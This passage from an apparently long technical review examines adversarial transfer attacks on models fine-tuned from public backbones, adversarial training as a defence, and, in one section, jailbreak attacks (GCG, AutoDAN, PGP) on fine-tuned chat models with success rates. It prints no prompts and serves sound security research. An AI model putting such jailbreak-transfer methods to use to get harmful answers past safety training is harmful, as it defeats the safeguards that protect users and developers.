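where f₁ is the output of the first layer. The pattern makes the first layer respond strongly everywhere, which drowns out the details that later layers need. This differs from Wang and colleagues' approach, which did badly at early layers because it had to reproduce a particular picture's edges. Flooding a layer is easier than imitating something with it. The strongest version of PAP also trains the pattern on random noise of varying brightness and contrast, so that it does not depend too much on what ImageNet pictures look like.

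Across ten downstream tasks, models fine-tuned from one ResNet-50 had an average error rate of 77.80% under attack. The average was 72.20% for a ResNet-101 and 95.30% for a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and computes a list of numbers, called a token, for each. Ban and Dong call these attack success rates, but the rates include pictures that the models misclassified before the attack. The rates also varied widely between tasks. For the ResNet-101, the rate was 94.99% on pets and 11.40% on house numbers.

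An attack that works well on the public model may transfer badly to models fine-tuned from it. UAP, an older universal perturbation method, fooled the public ResNet-101 on 88.14% of ImageNet pictures but fooled the fine-tuned models only 43.86% of the time on average. The basic version of PAP fooled the public model on 37.44% of ImageNet pictures and the fine-tuned models about 67% of the time.

Ban and Dong explain this with "gradient alignment", which measures how similar the attack's gradients are from one picture to the next. If the gradients are similar, a pattern learned from ImageNet should also work on other pictures. PAP has by far the highest alignment, 0.61, but the other methods do not fit the explanation. The one with the lowest alignment, 0.0008, came second on the fine-tuned models, at 59.39%.

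AdvEncoder, the attack in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023), also produces a universal perturbation, but it trains a generator network to make it. According to Zheng and colleagues, the training loss has one term for the picture's high-frequency content (its fine detail), one to preserve image quality and one to make the perturbation fool the model.

Zheng and colleagues' own method, Downstream Transfer Attack or DTA, computes a separate perturbation for each picture. It works on vision transformers and minimises the average similarity between the tokens of the clean picture and those of the altered one:

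L = (1/|T|) Σ cos( fₖ(x)ₜ , fₖ(x′)ₜ )

Here fₖ(x)ₜ is token t at layer k, and |T| is the number of tokens. The cosine is 1 when two tokens point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A low average means the altered picture's representation at that layer has little in common with the original's. Zheng and colleagues found that the lower this average was on the public model, the more often the picture fooled the fine-tuned one, so the attacker can estimate how likely an attack is to succeed without querying the target.

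DTA attacks the first layer, and stops there if the similarity drops below 0.25. Otherwise it attacks all the layers from a third of the way up at once, picks the four where similarity fell furthest, and starts again on those four. This search matters because the weakest layers depend on how the public model was trained. The table gives average error rates over ten tasks after full fine-tuning, with a budget of 10/255:

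| Pre-training method | Most vulnerable layers, of 12 | PAP | DTA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAE (reconstructs hidden parts of pictures) | 1 to 3 | 94.74% | 94.77% |
| DINO (learns without labels, by comparing pictures) | 7 to 9 | 23.02% | 88.13% |
| AugReg (learns from labels) | 11 and 12 | 34.39% | 96.44% |

Ban and Dong's transformer was an MAE model, which explains why attacking the first layer looked effective. On the other two kinds of transformer, PAP did poorly but DTA still worked. DTA's average success rate across all three was 93.11% after full fine-tuning and 95.22% when the developer used LoRA, which leaves the published weights frozen. The difference is only about two percentage points, so full fine-tuning gave these transformers almost no protection.

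Random guessing on a ten-class task such as CIFAR-10 gives a 90% error rate, so an attack that raises the error rate to about 90% has destroyed nearly all useful information.

A real attacker would probably do somewhat worse than the published figures. Zheng and colleagues tuned every attack's settings and reported the best result, and Ban and Dong tested their patterns at four points during optimisation and reported the best. An attacker who cannot test on the target would have to guess which settings work best.

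The newest of these attacks, TDAA, which Lei and colleagues published in May 2026, returns to imitating a chosen picture. Instead of optimising each alteration separately, it trains a generator G once, after which G produces a perturbation for any picture in one pass. The altered picture is x′ = x + G(x), and the training loss is

2 ‖E(x′) − E(xₜ)‖₂ + ‖x′ − x‖₂

where E is the public encoder and xₜ is the "threat image". The first term makes the features match those of the threat image, and the second keeps the alteration small. A single universal pattern can't do this job well, because different pictures need different changes to end up with the same features. When Lei and colleagues replaced the generator with a fixed pattern, the average share of animal photographs that received the attacker's label fell from 99.97% to 9.13%.

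They also attacked six encoders fine-tuned on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The attack produced the attacker's label for 84.26% of altered pictures on the most resistant encoder and for more than 99% on the other five. Wang and colleagues' attack had a success rate of 1.1% on their fully fine-tuned flower classifier.

Lei and colleagues say their rates are high because fine-tuning barely changed the encoders, but they don't report measuring the change. Targeting one label is also easier when there are ten labels than when there are 102. W-MSE and MoCo v3, the two encoders that resisted best on STL-10 while frozen, are not among the six. The paper also doesn't give a number for its perturbation limit. The result shows that targeted attacks can still work after fine-tuning, but the rates may not carry over to larger models or harder tasks.

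### One attack against five ways of training

It is hard to tell from these papers how much the developer's choice of training method matters, because they differ in so many ways. Chin and colleagues kept the attack and the architecture fixed and varied the training. They adapted their ImageNet ResNet-18 to five datasets: 120 dog breeds, 200 bird species, 40 human actions, 67 indoor scenes and 102 kinds of flower. All five are small, with 20 to 100 training pictures per class.

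For each dataset they trained a linear classifier, a fully fine-tuned model, an L2SP model, a DELTA model and a model from random weights. They then attacked all of them with the single-feature attack described above. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR, in per cent:

| Training method | Dogs | Birds | Actions | Indoor scenes | Flowers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear classifier | 84.22 / 96.06 | 67.02 / 96.47 | 73.64 / 92.49 | 72.54 / 88.95 | 88.52 / 86.40 |
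| Fine-tuning | 81.84 / 89.36 | 77.67 / 50.33 | 77.19 / 73.75 | 75.37 / 54.75 | 95.71 / 14.07 |
| L2SP | 83.82 / 94.08 | 77.51 / 50.08 | 77.22 / 92.16 | 75.15 / 66.73 | 95.63 / 16.75 |
| DELTA | 84.39 / 95.65 | 78.75 / 58.83 | 77.69 / 93.51 | 78.36 / 79.71 | 95.90 / 43.65 |
| From random weights | 70.77 / 5.99 | 69.76 / 6.14 | 51.90 / 5.82 | 59.93 / 6.73 | 87.38 / 3.00 |

The linear classifiers failed almost completely, as expected from the feature argument. Their error rates could not have reached 100%, because the attack always pushes the same feature, and pictures that belong to the class this feature favours are still classified correctly.

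Full fine-tuning reduced the ASR on every dataset, but by very different amounts. By the formula from the first section, the fine-tuned flower classifier would still get about 82% of all pictures right under attack, and the fine-tuned dog classifier only about 9%. The public features already suited the dog pictures, so fine-tuning may have changed them little. Fine-tuning may therefore give the least protection to developers whose task resembles the pre-training task.

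Keeping the public model's features during fine-tuning improves accuracy but also makes the resulting model easier to attack. DELTA, which keeps these features, had the best clean accuracy on all five datasets, but a higher attack success rate (ASR) than ordinary fine-tuning on each. Its ASR averaged 74.27%, compared with about 56% for ordinary fine-tuning.

The models trained from random weights serve as a control, since they share the public model's architecture but none of its weights. A budget of 0.4 allows changes large enough to ruin a picture for any classifier, yet the attack overturned at most 6.73% of these models' correct answers. Most of the damage to the fine-tuned models must therefore come from what they inherited from the public model.

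### Does distance from the public model explain the difference?

Chin and colleagues conjectured that a model is more vulnerable the more it resembles the public one. They measured resemblance in two ways. The weight distance is ‖θ − θ₀‖₂, where θ is the new model's weights. The feature distance compares the two models' outputs, ‖fₗ(x, θ) − fₗ(x, θ₀)‖₂, averaged over layers l and training pictures x. When they plotted ASR against each distance for the five methods on five datasets, ASR tended to fall as the distance grew. They report no correlation coefficient for either distance.

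This correlation could appear even if distance had no effect of its own. A linear classifier keeps the pre-trained backbone, so its distance is zero, while a network trained from random weights ends up far away. These two methods supply ten of the 25 points, and their very different success rates would push the plot towards a correlation wherever the other 15 fell. Chin and colleagues also trained the networks with random starting weights for longer than the fine-tuned ones (90,000 steps rather than 30,000) and with stronger weight decay, which keeps weights small.

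Distance is also an imperfect measure of similarity. If someone swapped h₁ and h₂ in the bird example, along with the matching weights in the last layer, the weights and features would both change, but the classifier would label every picture as before and make the same mistakes under attack.

Comparing methods that differ in one main respect gives better evidence. Adding DELTA's penalty on the feature distance to ordinary fine-tuning raised the ASR on every dataset, by between 6 and 30 percentage points. Chin and colleagues also trained DELTA from random weights instead of the public ones, a step towards Renofeation:

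| | Dogs | Birds | Actions | Indoor scenes | Flowers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASR, DELTA from public weights | 95.65% | 58.83% | 93.51% | 79.71% | 43.65% |
| ASR, DELTA from random weights | 37.93% | 7.28% | 60.83% | 38.48% | 14.30% |
| Feature distance, DELTA from random weights | 0.70 | 1.48 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

Clean accuracy fell by less than two points on each dataset. This is strong evidence that starting from the public weights makes a model easier to attack, although a longer training schedule may explain some of the difference.

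The last row fits the distance explanation less well. The flower model's features were the closest to the public model's, yet it had the second-lowest ASR. Differences between the tasks could explain this, but if so, a developer can't judge a model's vulnerability from its distance alone.

Ban and Dong's results raise a further doubt. They fine-tuned a model on STL-10 and tested it against PAP during training. After five passes through the data, it correctly classified 95.38% of clean pictures and 55.02% of attacked ones. By the nineteenth pass, clean accuracy had risen by 1.63 points, but accuracy under attack had fallen to 28.96%. They do not report how far the weights had moved at each stage, but if the model kept moving away from the public one, as one would expect, it became easier to attack as the distance grew.

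## How does this differ from a white-box attack, and how much weaker is it?

A white-box attacker runs a private copy of the developer's fine-tuned model, so PGD can follow the gradient of that model's classification loss. An attacker who has only the pre-trained model must use the public model's gradient instead, usually with a loss on its features.

An attacker who has only the pre-trained model also can't see the target model's decision boundary, the line between pictures that get different labels. A white-box attacker can tell when a picture is close to the boundary and needs only a tiny change. The pre-trained-only attacker has to make the largest change allowed to every picture and hope that it is enough.

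The white-box attacker can also test an input before submitting it. They can run PGD from fifty random starts and submit an input only if their copy of the target gets it wrong. The attacker with only the pre-trained model learns whether an input works after submitting it to the target. In a 2021 study cited by Arakelyan and colleagues, Katzir and Elovici found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial example would transfer to an unseen model.

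### Why the best direction on the public model can miss

Suppose a picture has two pixels, and the target outputs "wren" whenever a certain feature is above 0. The feature is 6 for this picture. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 8. They know that lowering the feature will change the label, so they lack only the target's weights. On the public model, brightening the first pixel by 1 raises the feature by 0.9, and brightening the second by 1 raises it by 0.2. So the attacker darkens both pixels by 8.

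The table gives the result on the public model and on three models that developers have fine-tuned from it (all the numbers are invented):

| Model | Effect of brightening pixel 1, pixel 2 | Feature after the attacker darkens both | Feature after a white-box attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | 0.9, 0.2 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| Lightly fine-tuned | 0.9, −0.1 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Fine-tuned further | 0.9, −0.6 | 3.6 | −6.0 |
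| Fine-tuned heavily | 0.5, −0.6 | 6.8 | −2.8 |

The attack still fools the lightly fine-tuned model, although it moves the second pixel the wrong way. Once the second pixel's effect reaches −0.6, darkening it cancels most of the effect of darkening the first, and the model still classifies the picture as a wren. On the heavily fine-tuned model, the attack raises the feature instead of lowering it. A white-box attacker would fool all three fine-tuned models by darkening the first pixel and brightening the second.

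We can put a number on the loss when the score is linear, as it is here. Let g be the gradient on the target and g₀ the gradient on the public model. The share of the white-box effect that the pre-trained-only attacker gets from the same budget is

ρ = Σ gᵢ · sign(g₀ᵢ) / Σ |gᵢ|

This ratio is 1 when the two gradients have the same sign at every pixel, and 0 when the helpful and harmful effects of the pixel changes cancel out. For the model that the developer fine-tuned further, it is 0.3/1.5, or 0.2, so the pre-trained-only attacker needs five times the budget for the same effect. A white-box attacker can fool that model with any budget above 4, while the pre-trained-only attacker needs a budget above 20. In an experiment with a budget of 8, only the white-box attacker would succeed, but both would succeed with a budget of 25.

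Real networks aren't linear, and the mismatch can build up from layer to layer. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pretrain to Pain*, derive it for video models. By the chain rule, the gradient of a deep network is a product of the gradients of its layers. Write Fᵢ for the gradient of layer i in the public model and Hᵢ for what fine-tuning adds to it. The difference between the attack step that the target calls for and the step that the public model suggests then depends on

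∇L · ( ∏(Fᵢ + Hᵢ) − ∏Fᵢ )

With two layers, the bracket contains three terms: F₁H₂, H₁F₂ and H₁H₂. Each further layer roughly doubles the number of terms, although many may be small or cancel. If the developer freezes the backbone, all the Hᵢ are zero and only the new head causes a mismatch. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (2024) derives a similar deviation for models fine-tuned from SAM, Meta's public model for outlining objects in pictures. These derivations explain why the attack can miss, but measuring how often it does takes experiments.

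### Attacks on 352 image classifiers

Arakelyan and colleagues ran the broadest test of how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker. They trained 352 classifiers from 21 public backbones, which covered five architectures and nine ways of pre-training without labels. They adapted the backbones to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes), and photographs of pets and of flowers. For each dataset, they either froze the backbone or updated all its weights, and added either one or three new layers on top.

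Each classifier then served as the target of attacks built using the other classifiers on the same backbone, for a total of about 20,000 comparisons. Sixteen versions of a backbone give 240 ordered pairs, or about 5,000 across all 21 backbones, so the total must count the same pairs under several attacks.

In these attacks, the attacker downloads the backbone and fine-tunes it into a surrogate, guessing at how the developer fine-tuned the target. The surrogate differs from the target in the dataset, the layers trained, the number of new layers, or several of these at once. The attacker runs FGSM or PGD on the surrogate and submits the resulting adversarial examples to the target. The drop in success compared with a white-box attack shows how much the wrong guess weakens the attack.

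Their "backbone attack" does without a surrogate. It needs only the published backbone and the picture:

1. Compute the backbone's features z₀ for the clean picture and keep them fixed.
2. Add random noise to the picture, within the budget ε.
3. Compute the features z of the altered picture, and the loss 1 − cos(z, z₀).
4. Take a PGD step that raises the loss.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times, then submit the picture.

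Besides guarding against an unlucky start, the random noise gives PGD a nonzero gradient for its first step. The cosine of the clean features with themselves is 1, the highest possible value, so the gradient at the clean picture is zero. Without the noise, PGD would have only rounding error to follow.

The cosine also ignores the overall size of the features. If an alteration doubled every feature, the loss would still be zero, and a linear classifier with equal biases would still choose the same label. The attack therefore uses its allowed alteration to change the features' relative values. The attack by Zheng and colleagues also lowers a cosine but searches for the weakest layers, whereas this one uses only the backbone's final output.

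Surrogate attacks weakened most when the attacker guessed wrong about whether the developer had retrained the whole backbone. A wrong guess about the dataset had the next largest effect, and a wrong guess about the number of new layers hardly mattered. When the target's backbone was frozen, surrogate attacks were close to white-box attacks in success rate. When the developer had updated all the weights, they were much weaker, and what the attacker knew made almost no difference.

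Arakelyan and colleagues measured the entropy of each target's output, which is high when the model spreads its confidence over many classes, and tested which choices explained the differences under attack. The F-statistic, which is around 1 when a choice has no effect, was 1,238.7 for whether the target's developer had retrained the backbone but 0.5 for the same choice in the surrogate. For the choice of dataset, it was 1,184.1 for the target and 5.0 for the surrogate. Entropy does not measure attack success, but these results also suggest that what the developer did mattered far more than how the attacker built the surrogate.

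The backbone attack did better than almost all the surrogate attacks. Arakelyan and colleagues report that it worked well regardless of how the developer had tuned the target. They also report that, on average, it shifted the target's output probabilities more than white-box attacks did. A larger shift doesn't necessarily mean more errors, though, because a picture counts only as misclassified or not, however far the probabilities move.

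They also compared knowing the backbone's weights with knowing everything else. They trained two sets of classifiers from one ResNet-50 backbone, with identical settings except for the batch size (the number of pictures per training step). One set served as targets. The other served as surrogates, representing an attacker who knew the dataset, the layers trained and the number of new layers, but not the target's final weights. On average, the backbone attack did at least as well as the attack using surrogates. They conclude that knowing the backbone's weights helps an attacker as much as knowing all the other information together.

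The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that an attacker who already has the backbone gains little by learning the developer's recipe and training a surrogate with it. The surrogates started from the same public backbone as the targets, so the attacker who supposedly knew everything except the target's weights also had the backbone's weights. Even this narrower conclusion might depend on the choice of loss, because the backbone attack distorts features while the surrogate attacks raise a classification loss.

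### Does the backbone attack come close to white-box strength?

Arakelyan and colleagues describe the backbone attack as approaching white-box performance and beating a strong black-box method, the Square attack. Square is a query-efficient random search that keeps the changes that help. They allowed it only 10 queries per picture, to simulate real-world limits, while their review of earlier work gives the usual range as 1,000 to 100,000. Ten queries is a fair limit for modelling a service that blocks suspicious users quickly, but beating Square under that limit is little evidence of how the backbone attack compares with query-based attacks in general.

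The white-box comparison is better because its PGD attack used up to four times the usual number of steps. However, half of the training set-ups left the backbone frozen. Against those targets the attacker lacks only the new layers, so we would expect a result close to white-box. Averaging over frozen and fully fine-tuned targets hides the result for the fully fine-tuned ones, where the attacker also lacks the backbone's final weights. The paper also gives no value for ε, and a large enough ε can make a weak attack look as good as a strong one, as the two-pixel example shows.

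The gaps between the attacks appear in charts, and the tables contain no white-box rates. One table does give average transfer success for each backbone:

| Dataset | Lowest of the 21 backbones | Highest of the 21 backbones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.71% | 89.86% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.38% | 98.96% |
| Pets | 44.10% | 50.12% |
| Flowers | 24.91% | 49.77% |

These rates include pictures that the target misclassified before the attack, so high rates are hard to interpret. On both CIFAR sets, the backbones pre-trained to colour black-and-white pictures all have rates within about two points of the error rate for random guessing (90% and 99%). The attack may have destroyed all the useful information, or the classifiers may have barely worked to begin with. Three of these backbones also have exactly the same rate on flowers, 24.91%, which the attack alone is unlikely to have produced.

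The claim is well supported for frozen backbones, where theory already predicts it. It is plausible for full fine-tuning, but the evidence is weaker.

### An earlier comparison with a weak white-box attack

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2020) had already compared the two kinds of attacker, using only single-step FGSM on 32-by-32-pixel images, mostly of digits. Its attacker with only the pre-trained model had an advantage that most such attackers lack. The public model and the target sorted images into the same classes, so the attacker could raise the public model's classification loss.

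Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier of house numbers to read handwritten digits, which made it more robust to a white-box attack but less robust to an attacker with only the pre-trained model. Its accuracy under the white-box attack was 84.96%, compared with 50.86% for the same network trained from random weights. Both figures are for a perturbation budget of 0.125, with pixels scaled from −1 to 1.

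The ranking reversed when the attacker used the public model to craft the attack. On digits from US mail, with the same budget, the network trained from random weights stayed above 80% accuracy, while one fine-tuned from a public model for handwritten digits fell to 17.53%. The developer in this test had only 74 training pictures, so fine-tuning may have barely changed the public model. In a third version, the attacker's surrogate and the target were both derived from another public model, and accuracy under attack was 70.59%.

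To compare the attackers, Zhang and colleagues define

γ = (a_b − a_w) / a_w

where a_b is the target's accuracy when the attack comes from another model and a_w is its accuracy under a white-box attack. A positive γ means that the white-box attack did more damage. In the test with 74 pictures and a budget of 0.125, γ was negative, so the attack from the public model did more damage than the white-box one.

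A white-box attacker can also download the public model, try the altered pictures from both models on the private copy, and submit whichever works, so they can do at least as well as an attacker who has only the public model. A negative γ therefore shows that FGSM was not the best white-box attack available. The same caution applies when a transfer attack is reported to be nearly as strong as a white-box attack, because the result depends on how good the white-box attack was.

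Zhang and colleagues also varied the public model. When its training pictures looked more like the target's, the fine-tuned model was more accurate and resisted white-box attacks better, but it was also more vulnerable to the attack from the public model. That fits the attack's high success rate on dog breeds in Chin and colleagues' experiments.

### Language models

The cleanest measurement of how much weaker an attack is without the target's weights comes from language models. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) ran the same attack methods with and without access to the target. They studied jailbreaks, prompts that make a chat model give harmful answers it would normally refuse. They fine-tuned each of eight public chat models on five tasks, including general instructions, programming and school mathematics. An automated judge decided whether the answers to 100 harmful requests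 were harmful.

GCG and AutoDAN are two established methods of searching for such prompts. PGP, Tan and colleagues' own method, searches without using the fine-tuned model. The table gives average success over the five fine-tuned models, first when the search ran on the fine-tuned model itself and then when it ran only on the public one.

| Public model | GCG, white-box | GCG, public model only | AutoDAN, white-box | AutoDAN, public model only | PGP |
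| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 15.8% | 6.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.6% | 9.4% | 7.0% | 2.8% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 47.0% | 19.4% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43.8% | 17.2% | 100.0% | 78.6% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 48.4% | 17.8% | 82.0% | 52.4% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.0% | 30.0% | 89.4% | 60.6% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 65.0% | 24.4% | 53.6% | 28.2% | 67.2% |
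| Baichuan 2 7B | 70.2% | 39.6% | 87.4% | 50.4% | 85.6% |

Averaged over the eight families, GCG succeeds 49.8% of the time with the target's weights and 21.9% without them. AutoDAN falls from 60.3% to 37.3%. GCG's success rate therefore drops by more than half and AutoDAN's by more than a third. The true drop may be slightly smaller, because Tan and colleagues count a transferred prompt only if it also works on the public model.

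PGP averages 75.9%, more than either white-box attack. It beats white-box GCG on all eight families and white-box AutoDAN on four. But PGP is a different method, so this comparison doesn't show how much access to the target's weights helps by itself. PGP also uses surrogates that the attacker fine-tunes from the same public model. In the experiment, these were the other four fine-tuned models in the family, which may resemble the target more than a real attacker's surrogates would.

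The developer's fine-tuning method made little difference to PGP. On models trained for general instructions, PGP's average success rate was 75.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, 77.0% with LoRA and 66.9% after further training on human preferences. Chin and colleagues found a much larger spread between their frozen and fine-tuned bird classifiers. The difference may be because a chat model fine-tuned on instructions still does much the same job as before.

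An attacker who guesses the wrong public model does worse, but PGP still often succeeded more than 60% of the time across families. With Llama 2 13B as the source, its success rate across families averaged only about 37%. Methods borrowed from image classification did badly. An adaptation of Ban and Dong's attack succeeded between 1.8% and 11.0% of the time.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether an attacker can predict which prompts will transfer. A simple classifier that used the public model's internal features did this with about 75% accuracy for a fine-tuned model it had not seen. In the main experiment, only about 24% of GCG's prompts transferred within this family, and on a set with that proportion, always predicting failure would be right 76% of the time.

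All eight public models date from 2023 or 2024 and are small, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

### Video, segmentation and other kinds of data

Researchers have since used the attack on many other kinds of model. Lu and colleagues tested theirs on 24 video tasks, including answering questions about a clip. *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) uses a public model to attack classifiers of satellite and aerial images. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) attacks private models that process EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) without querying them. It concludes that keeping the fine-tuned weights private does not necessarily prevent such attacks.

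In *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025) used only SAM's public encoder to attack segmentation models that kept the encoder unchanged, models that added small trained modules to it, and fully fine-tuned models. On five datasets, their attack did up to 12.7% better than earlier ones. Those were also transfer attacks, so the gain does not measure how much weaker the attack is than a white-box attack.

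*VEAttack* (2025), which attacks vision-language models (models that answer questions about pictures), allows larger pixel changes when the attacker knows less. It attacks these models through CLIP, a public image encoder that many of them contain, and limits pixel changes to 2/255 or 4/255. The limit rises to 8/255 when the attacker has a differently trained version of CLIP, and to 16/255 when the attack is transferred between CLIP and other encoders. Success rates from the three settings are therefore not comparable. The limits follow the conventions of earlier studies, so they don't show how much larger the changes must be for a less informed attacker to succeed.

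A low transfer rate is also poor evidence that a target is robust. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) studied classifiers that tell real media from AI-generated fakes, and found that attack success depended heavily on the pairing of surrogate and target, with a strong effect from shared pre-training. An attack may fail because the surrogate is badly matched, and an attacker able to probe the target could look for a better one. In the two-pixel example, the heavily fine-tuned model completely resists the attack from the public model, but a white-box attacker fools it with the same budget.

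## What does three-step PGD adversarial training do, and why is it a rival defence?

Adversarial training aims to produce a model that gives the right label whatever alteration the attacker chooses within the budget. If it succeeds, it doesn't matter which model the attacker used to compute the alteration. A developer can therefore use it against an attacker who has only the public pre-trained model, even though it wasn't designed for that attacker.

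### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training pictures low. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss on each picture with the highest loss that any allowed alteration can cause:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of allowed alterations, which in most of this work means every δ that changes no pixel by more than the budget ε. The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimisation is the training. Finding the exact inner maximum is impractical for a large network, so the developer estimates it with PGD. With three PGD steps, one round of training goes like this:

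1. Take a batch of training pictures and their correct labels.
2. Move each picture to a random point within the budget, or leave it as it is.
3. Take one PGD step that raises the current model's loss.
4. Repeat step 3 twice more.
5. Compute the loss on the altered pictures, still with their correct labels, and update the weights to lower it.
6. Discard the altered pictures and go on to the next batch.

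The developer has to make new alterations each time because those that worked against the old weights may not work against the new ones. Fine-tuning uses the same loop but starts from the public model's weights.

Step 5 treats the altered pictures as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which alteration is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and δ is the true worst case. A small step that lowers the loss at δ then also lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network attacked with PGD, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial pictures still fell steadily during training.

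### Why it covers an attacker who has only the public model

Suppose the attacker submits x + a, where a is within S. However they chose a, the loss on their picture can't be higher than the maximum over S. The usual loss for a classifier is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. If the maximum is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the correct label has more than half the probability at every point in S, and no attack within the budget can change the answer. In terms of accuracy,

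accuracy under any attack within S ≥ share of pictures that the model gets right for every δ in S

In the two-pixel example, the feature is 6, and the model outputs "wren" as long as the feature stays above 0. An attacker with a budget of 8 can lower it by at most 8(|g₁| + |g₂|), where g₁ and g₂ are the effects of brightening each pixel by 1. Suppose adversarial training produces a model with effects of 0.5 and −0.2 (invented, like the rest of the example). This attacker can then lower the feature by at most 5.6, to 0.4. An attacker with the same budget who follows the public model and darkens both pixels lowers it only to 3.6.

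Mądry and colleagues measured something close to this on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and a wide ResNet that they trained in three ways. They attacked each version with PGD, computed either on the target itself or on a separately trained copy:

| Accuracy | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training | Seven-step adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean pictures | 95.2% | 90.3% | 87.3% |
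| Attack from an ordinarily trained copy | 0.0% | 56.5% | 86.0% |
| Attack from a copy with seven-step training | 79.7% | 71.6% | 64.2% |
| White-box attack, 20 steps | 3.5% | 0.0% | 45.8% |

The network with seven-step training lost only 1.3 points of accuracy to the attack from an ordinary copy, and its accuracy under both transfer attacks was well above its white-box accuracy. The copies shared the target's architecture but not its starting weights. An attacker who has those weights might do better, though still no better than the worst case.

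The middle column shows why the argument doesn't work in reverse. With one-step training, accuracy under the attack from an ordinary copy rose from zero to 56.5%. But the white-box attack fooled the same network on every picture, and so did a transfer attack from another network with one-step training. A developer who tested only with the attack from an ordinary copy would wrongly think the defence was fairly good. Resistance to one surrogate is useful against an attacker who has only that surrogate, but it doesn't imply resistance to other attackers.

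### When the argument applies

The argument covers only alterations within the per-pixel limit used in training. S. Wang and colleagues' attack limits visible distortion instead, and Rezaei and Liu's original attack has no limit, so the training does not guarantee protection against either attack.

For the defence to hold, the attacker's budget also has to be no larger than the one used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy dropped sharply when the attack's budget rose slightly above that. This is a serious problem for the comparison with Renofeation, because Chin and colleagues attack with a budget of 0.4, or 102 brightness levels out of 255, while adversarial training on photographs generally uses 4 or 8 levels. A budget of 0.4 lets the attacker raise black to 0.4 and lower white to 0.6,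 which leaves a fifth of the original contrast.

Training at a budget as large as Chin and colleagues' 0.4 may not be possible. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of an image classifier with seven PGD steps and a budget of 24/255, less than a quarter of that size. The fine-tuned classifier labelled only 2.94% of clean pictures correctly. So any protection that adversarial training gives against an attack at 0.4 probably has to come from something other than the guarantee, such as general changes in the features the network uses.

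The developer also minimises the worst-case loss on training pictures, but the attacker alters new pictures. Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, cite earlier work in which accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was more than 50 percentage points higher on the training pictures than on the test pictures. CIFAR-10 has thousands of training pictures per class. A developer who fine-tunes on 20 to 100 per class, as Chin and colleagues did, could well see a larger gap.

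Finally, the robustness must hold against attacks stronger than the one used to measure it. Accuracy under one attack is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because a stronger attack may exist. One of Zhao and Bagchi's dog-breed classifiers kept 68.96% accuracy under ten PGD steps with a budget of 4/255. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four stronger attacks, it kept 52.8% on a sample of 1,000 pictures. A developer who relied on the first figure would overestimate the protection by at least 16 points, subject to sampling error.

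Researchers can compute the worst case exactly for very small networks. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) did this in *Fast is better than free* for a digit classifier trained against PGD. At a budget of 0.1, the classifier's accuracy under PGD was 97.66%, and they proved that no attack could bring it below 96.7%. At 0.3, the calculation was too slow.

### How far three steps reach

Three steps may not cover the whole budget. Starting from a clean input, three steps of 2/255 reach only 6/255, so a developer who intends to train with a budget of 8/255 never trains the network on the outermost quarter of the range. Mądry and colleagues used the same step size and budget but took seven steps, enough to reach the limit in four and have three left to change direction.

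A random start helps some pixels and hinders others. A pixel that begins at −8 needs eight steps of 2 to reach +8, while one that begins at +2 needs three. The last column of this table gives the share of pixels that could get from a uniformly random start to the edge on a given side, if every step pushed them that way:

| Settings, with a budget of 8/255 | Furthest change from a clean start | Pixels that can reach a given edge from a random start |
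| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 steps of 2/255 | 6/255 | 37.5% |
| 3 steps of 4/255 | 8/255 | 75% |
| 7 steps of 2/255 | 8/255 | 87.5% |
| 1 step of 10/255 | 8/255 | 62.5% |

With three steps, the step size must be at least a third of the budget to reach the edge from a clean start, and at least two thirds to guarantee reaching it from any start. Larger steps follow the loss less closely because the gradient may be out of date by the end of each step.

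Falling slightly short of the attack's budget in training doesn't necessarily ruin the defence. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a network with single steps of 7/255 and attacked it at 8/255. It kept 45.35% accuracy, compared with 36.35% when the training step was the full 8/255. But a large shortfall would matter. Three steps of 0.01, the size that Chin and colleagues use in their attack, would reach only 0.03, far short of the attack's budget of 0.4. Chin and colleagues don't say what step size or budget they used for training.

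### What each step costs

Each PGD step requires a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. The weight update requires one more of each. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, therefore estimate that training with K steps takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. By this estimate, training with three steps takes half as much computation as training with seven.

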